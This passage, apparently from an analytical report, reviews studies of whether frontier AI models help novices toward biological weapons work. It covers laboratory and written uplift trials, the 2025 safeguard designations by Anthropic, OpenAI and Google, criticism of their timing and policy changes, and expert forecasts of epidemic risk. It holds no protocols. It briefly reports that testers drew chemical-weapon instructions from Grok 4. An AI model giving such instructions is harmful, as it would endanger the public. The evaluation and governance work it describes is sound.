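Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results of each task to improve the estimates for the others. They estimated that participants with AI models succeeded at a typical task about 1.4 times as often as those with only the internet (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that AI models helped at all was about 86%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that the planned one was uninformative, so it deserves less weight.

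Progress within each task showed the same pattern. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site says it has "some confidence there was not a large effect" and sees signs of modest help.

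The conversations suggest why the help was modest. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often gave wrong answers about cloning, where participants had to work out which pieces of DNA and materials they needed. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no quicker to request the right ones. Most participants in both groups failed at cloning, so the models were least useful for one of the hardest steps.

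Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models increasingly believed that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result changed some expert opinion. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents knew the result. By then, respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain part of the convergence.

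### A pilot at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a smaller laboratory study. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

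On the first attempt, three of the five participants with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes both success rates hard to interpret. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper reports one additional success in the internet-only group but raises that group's total from one to three.

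The researchers learned more from watching people work. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The later version, o1, did not make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how models help or hinder people, because novices differ too much for small trials to produce reliable statistics. Even Active Site's trial, which had 153 participants, may have been too small for that.

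### Trials at a desk

Models helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, covered eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer tasks, mostly one each, with or without models. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were much the same as those in the laboratory trial.

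Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with no biology training scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. Expert virologists had scored about 22%.

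These are large effects, though the written results come from only ten people. The models on their own often scored higher than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. About half of the participants were unsure what to believe when they compared answers from different models.

The exception was a long virology design task, on which people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

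Amazon's trial of attack planning had less alarming results for biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an unreleased model with people who had little relevant training. The biology participants had taken at least one university-level course in the subject but had not completed a degree in it. Some participants planned with only a search engine, some used the model from the start, and some used it on the second day to improve a plan they had written without it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

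Graders sometimes rated the model's instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the novices' plans only for radiological weapons. This shows that a model can give expert-level answers without making novices' plans measurably better, though the model may still have given some help with biology. Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 found a clear improvement. Differences in the models, tasks and grading could all explain the contrast.

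Anthropic's later trials tested people with much more training. With Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high as an internet-only group on a written task about reconstructing a virus. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Average scores were 64% with a model and 37% with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

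The Mythos Preview scores give a multiple of about 1.7, compared with 2.53 for Opus 4. This does not mean that Mythos Preview was less useful. Its control group of biologists scored 37%, so the multiple could not have exceeded 2.7, whereas the maximum in the Opus 4 trial was 4.

### Why better plans need not produce better results

Even the high-scoring plans in the Opus 4 trial contained critical failures. A plan can earn marks for the parts it gets right and still get an essential part wrong, which would make the experiment fail.

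People doing laboratory work can also learn from their own failures, which makes a model's advice less useful to them than it would be in a written exercise. Participants in Active Site's trial could see that a culture had died and try again. More than half of the internet-only group eventually succeeded at cell culture, which researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

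If models mainly save time, they will help people who have two days to write a plan more than people who have eight weeks to complete a task. That would fit the finding that people with models mastered cell culture earlier, although the difference in final success was less certain.

Physical skill explains some of the gap too, and the popularity of YouTube suggests that participants needed to see techniques demonstrated. But most of the mistakes in cloning were errors of information that a better model could avoid. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the questions in most biology tests, using technical terms that help a model give a useful answer. A novice may not know those terms. In their trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, though those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

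### Would the result have cleared the 2025 models?

If Active Site's result had been available in May 2025, Anthropic could have argued that Opus 4 passed, because the 95% interval for completing the core tasks has an upper end of 2.62 times, just below the company's limit of 2.8 times.

The argument would have been weak, however, because the trial covered only part of what an attacker must do. Participants did the core laboratory tasks as separate exercises, and they did not have to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or turn the product into a weapon. If a model made success in the laboratory 1.42 times as likely and also doubled the chance of getting through all the other stages, the overall uplift would be 2.84 times, slightly over Anthropic's limit. The trial also didn't test Opus 4 by itself, since Claude models produced only about a quarter of the text that participants generated.

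OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have concluded even less from the result. Neither company's threshold includes a number to compare the result with, and Hong and colleagues do not name ChatGPT agent or Deep Think among the models they provided. A null result, with no significant difference between the groups, would therefore not have let the companies rule out uplift again, though it would have made it harder to claim that the models had crossed their thresholds. METR likewise treats the trial as a reason to think the risk was lower than written tests implied, but not as a sufficient basis for a decision by itself.

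The trial does not settle how much AI models help trained people. An experienced biologist is more likely to notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, but has less to gain on basic tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for people with PhDs and by 0.25 points for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. All the trials with PhD-level biologists have been written exercises. Righetti expects laboratory trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

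Longer access could widen the gap or close it. The group with models was further along at almost every step when the trial stopped, so more of its members might have finished with another two months. But with enough time the internet-only group might have caught up, as slower learners often do.

Newer models are likely to make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in cloning. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last 15 days of the trial, and Active Site did not give them specialised biology systems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a model can be more capable when software lets it plan and use outside tools. Neither laboratory trial used a model released in 2026. Righetti recommends repeating such trials about twice a year, and the internet-only group's completion rate of 6.6% is a baseline for the next one.

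## Outside criticism of the timing

Some critics of the 2025 decisions thought the companies should have acted sooner, or had loosened their promises shortly before those promises would have applied. Others thought the companies had warned of the risk before the evidence justified it. The table lists the events in order. Its dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come mainly from PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a chronology by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

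| Date in 2025 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | OpenAI | Releases deep research without a system card |
| February | Anthropic | Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 and warns that its next model may need ASL-3 |
| Late February | OpenAI | Publishes the deep research card, with its first "on the cusp" warning |
| 25 March | Google | Releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card |
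| 31 March | Anthropic | Revises its safety policy (version 2.1) |
| 16 April | OpenAI | Releases o3 and o4-mini, rated below High, in the same week as a revised framework |
| 16 April | Google | Publishes a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 28 April | Google | Expands the card to 17 pages |
| 14 May | Anthropic | Revises its safety policy again (version 2.2) |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |
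| June | Google DeepMind | Reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro is below its CBRN alert threshold |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Warns that it expects upcoming models to reach High |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT agent and treats it as High |
| 1 August | Google DeepMind | Releases Deep Think and cannot rule out that it has reached the CCL |
| 5 and 7 August | OpenAI | Releases gpt-oss, rated below High, then GPT-5, whose reasoning model it treats as High |

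### Three months between o3 and ChatGPT agent

The argument that OpenAI acted late starts with its own system card, which reports SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that gained little from combining sources. By then, o3 had been available for three months without the High designation. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a newsletter published the day after the agent's release, described the same pattern. It still credited OpenAI with taking precautions, and quoted Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards.

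Barak's defence calls the earlier release into question. If the agent was only a little more capable than o3, it's hard to see why strong safeguards were essential for the agent in July but optional for o3 in April. OpenAI's best answer is that o3 already had some of them, including a monitor that could block biological answers. The label changed more abruptly than the models' abilities or protections. That is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI underrated o3 or was being careful with the agent.

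OpenAI looks better compared with xAI, which had released Grok 4 a week earlier without any safety information. Transformer reported that testers then obtained detailed instructions from it for making chemical weapons. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users within days of launching it on 25 March. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that the company had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports. It had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

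Google first replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report would follow. Its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, then said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would accompany the production version. The card appeared 22 days after the launch and did not mention outside testing. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its tests before releasing the model, but said it might have finished them and withheld the results. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It published details of specific evaluations on 28 April, 34 days after the launch.

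In late August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter about the delay, which PauseAI published. Google DeepMind responded that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). TIME learned that Google had given the institute access only after 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have affected the decision to release the model.

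PauseAI based its complaint on two of the Seoul pledges. The first was to assess a model's risks before deploying it. PauseAI claims only that Google broke the spirit of this pledge, since the company says it did its own tests in time. The second was to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. The complaint is stronger on this pledge, because Google did not answer direct questions about the institute in April and confirmed the institute's role only in August.

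Because Google DeepMind did not report its CBRN results until June, the public had to rely on Google's assurance that the model was safe while millions of people were already using it. Google DeepMind placed the model below even the alert threshold, so none of this shows that a biological designation came late.

OpenAI's delay with deep research received less attention but arguably left more undisclosed. That card also came 22 days after the release, as TIME noted, and it contained OpenAI's first "on the cusp" warning.

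### No public test that rules danger out

After Anthropic released Opus 4, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that several models on sale with lighter safeguards might already be above their makers' thresholds. He named o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For o3, he put the chance at perhaps 35%, assuming a user who could draw out its full abilities. He did not claim that any of the models was probably above its threshold, and he acknowledged that he lacked expertise in some of the relevant fields.

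Greenblatt's reasoning starts with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which all these models beat expert virologists. He considered it perhaps the best test of the ability that matters most. A company that wants to keep ordinary safeguards on such a model needs another test that the model fails, and Greenblatt found none that outsiders could examine. Anthropic's planning trial came closest, but Anthropic had not explained why it chose its limit on uplift, why a low score would exclude the worst scenarios, or whether the participants had learned to use Claude well. The trial also had not covered o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Greenblatt thought Anthropic had done the best testing of the three companies, but that the public evidence was consistent with its having picked thresholds that gave the answer it wanted.

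Greenblatt recommended that companies state their uncertainty, ideally in numbers, and pay experts with no conflict of interest to examine the decisions and publish their conclusions. Publishing much more about the tests could also work, but companies fear the details would help attackers, and the experts can read them in private. If a company believed the benefits of a release outweighed the deaths it might cause, he wanted it to admit this. He accepted that it might have to tell only the experts, because a public admission could encourage people to attempt an attack.

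One reader doubted that any legal department would approve such a statement. Another replied that the thresholds were high for good reason, and that the gap between the evidence and the companies' claims was mostly a failure of the tests. Even if the tests are at fault, a company still lacks the evidence it needs to clear a model.

The companies' documents only partly address his criticism. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both cited security as a reason for withholding details, which explains keeping them from the public but not from an independent auditor. OpenAI came closest to his proposal in August, when it had outsiders review its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, though on narrow terms. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to hold the company accountable, to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

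Greenblatt offered the 35% figure as a guess, and nobody can check it. His case for audits doesn't depend on it, because even if all the models he named were harmless, a reader in 2025 had no good way to confirm it.

### What forecasters expected

A survey published in July 2025 bears on whether o3 deserved more attention than it got. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again assuming AI had reached various abilities.

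| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how such teams score, and concluded that o3 already matched the best one when it was released in April 2025. AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

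The experts gave both estimates, 0.3% and 1.5%, before learning about o3, so the higher figure was not a revision in response to it. It was their estimate for a scenario in which AI reached this level by early 2026. Experts picturing that scenario may also have assumed faster progress in other AI abilities, so virology advice may not account for the whole difference.

A later survey suggests that experts did not raise their estimates that far. From August 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about Active Site's laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had passed the test by then. A group that accepted the earlier conditional estimate should have answered closer to 1.5%, but the comparison is rough because the panels differed and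 the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

Greenblatt guessed that current models with no safeguards would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year. This is higher than the survey implies, unless the epidemics are very large. The survey's increase of 1.2 percentage points in annual risk amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people. The average epidemic would have to kill about 4.2 million people to reach 50,000.

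The 0.4% estimate is the survey's best support for acting early. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study behind the survey, presents it as the encouraging result because it means the experts thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. But a developer can take only some of those precautions. Governments would have to require the screening, and the experts also assumed that frontier models would stay closed, which no safeguard on ChatGPT agent could ensure.

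### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic faced a different complaint, that it had changed its promises as its models approached the threshold. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the higher level of danger would be defined before its models reached the lower one. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, a freelance journalist reported that the policy still did not define ASL-4.

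An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". An October 2024 revision had turned the levels into sets of safeguards, so the company no longer had to define the next level in advance. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its policy did contain the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Before releasing Opus 4, the company had tested whether the model could help state weapons programmes. One critic who had repeated the charge online withdrew it and apologised.

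Anthropic had also originally promised to set out "warning sign evaluations" before it trained an ASL-3 model. These tests would show that a model was getting close to ASL-4. The journalist found no such detail in the 2025 policy. Others asked where it described the ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had not published even though it had defined the capabilities that would require them.

Another possible defence is that Anthropic had not reached ASL-3 in the sense the 2023 promise meant, because it had not confirmed that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Anthropic stressed that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. This defence may fit the wording of the promise, but it fits the purpose poorly, because a company that can't tell whether it has passed one threshold has just as much need to prepare for the next. On this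 reading, Anthropic could also avoid the promise forever by never confirming that a model was over the threshold, and it has treated its models as possibly over the threshold ever since.

Anthropic had withdrawn the promise seven weeks before the release. In its March changes, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define tests for the next level ahead of time. It promised instead to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's website mentions the new commitment but not the old one, and readers had to find the removal in a linked document. The charge that Anthropic dropped a promise shortly before it would have mattered, and did little to draw attention to this, is therefore right, but the charge that it broke a promise still in force is wrong.

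The spokesperson objected to the idea that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process guards against careless changes, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance has to agree to them. Anthropic sometimes reports its own lapses. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

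These revisions matter beyond one company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

### A footnote about insiders

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. The earlier standard excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state, while the new one excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

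In Greenblatt's reading, Anthropic no longer had to stop theft by any employee with access to the systems that process a model's weights, and he thought that group might include a large share of the technical staff. This gap could also weaken the defence against outsiders, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the danger from amateurs. Greenblatt replied that other groups might steal a valuable model for their own reasons, and it could then spread to anyone.

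Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had changed the wording because its security did not meet the old version, which could mean that it had been breaking its own policy. He listed innocent explanations as well. For instance, the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 since February, so it may have found late in the work that one requirement was impractical. Outsiders can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right, which is why Greenblatt wanted outside auditors here too. He did not think that slightly weaker security for Opus 4 was a serious danger in itself.

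OpenAI also revised its framework in the week it released o3. Kahn and Nolan reported that the new version no longer covered persuasion. It also allowed the company to consider releasing a model with critical risks if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some governance experts praised the clearer rules, while others were alarmed. Both companies therefore made their precautionary designations under policies they had rewritten in roughly the previous three months, so it is harder to treat those policies as a fixed standard.

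### Publicity and premature alarm

The accusation that the whole exercise was publicity came mostly from online discussions. In the argument over the insider footnote, one commenter wrote that such policies exist only to make a company look responsible and "hype up how powerful a given model ended up". Greenblatt agreed that Anthropic's policy had little force but said its employees did not see it as public relations.

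The companies' behaviour partly supports this accusation. Anthropic's chief scientist discussed the danger with TIME for an article published on release day, which brought the model attention. But Google left CBRN weapons out of its launch announcement for Deep Think, which a company trying to advertise the danger would be unlikely to do. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would block some legitimate questions and annoy paying customers. A warning can be both justified and good publicity, so evidence about motives would not settle whether the safeguards were needed.

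The review by Peppin and colleagues, the main scholarly argument that the alarm was premature, predates the designations and rests on a few small studies. Even RAND's trial, which did have a comparison group, had no group that used a model without the internet, so it could not show how much the model contributed by itself.

The companies had announced only that they could no longer rule out chatbots helping novices build biological weapons, and such thin evidence makes that claim more reasonable. It is a good argument against the stronger claim that chatbots can provide this help, so the complaint applies better to people who repeated the news as though Anthropic had confirmed the danger.

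Later results gave the sceptics some support. Three months after the first round of its second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute told participants the results of Active Site's trial, and 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But Active Site published the trial nine months after the release of Opus 4, so a company that had waited for this result before adding safeguards would have waited a long time.

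The survey's results are also a reason for caution about relying on specialists, as all three companies did in their red-teaming. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with models to complete the core laboratory tasks, while the median superforecaster expected 16%. The true figure was 5.2%. The virologists mainly underestimated how hard their own work is for beginners. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, so they thought a model would raise the chance of success by about a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double.

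The median participant expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median participant would put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.7%. The institute's earlier panel had also expected slow progress on the VCT, but o3 had already matched the best virologists before the institute published those forecasts. The newer expectation of slow progress may still prove right.
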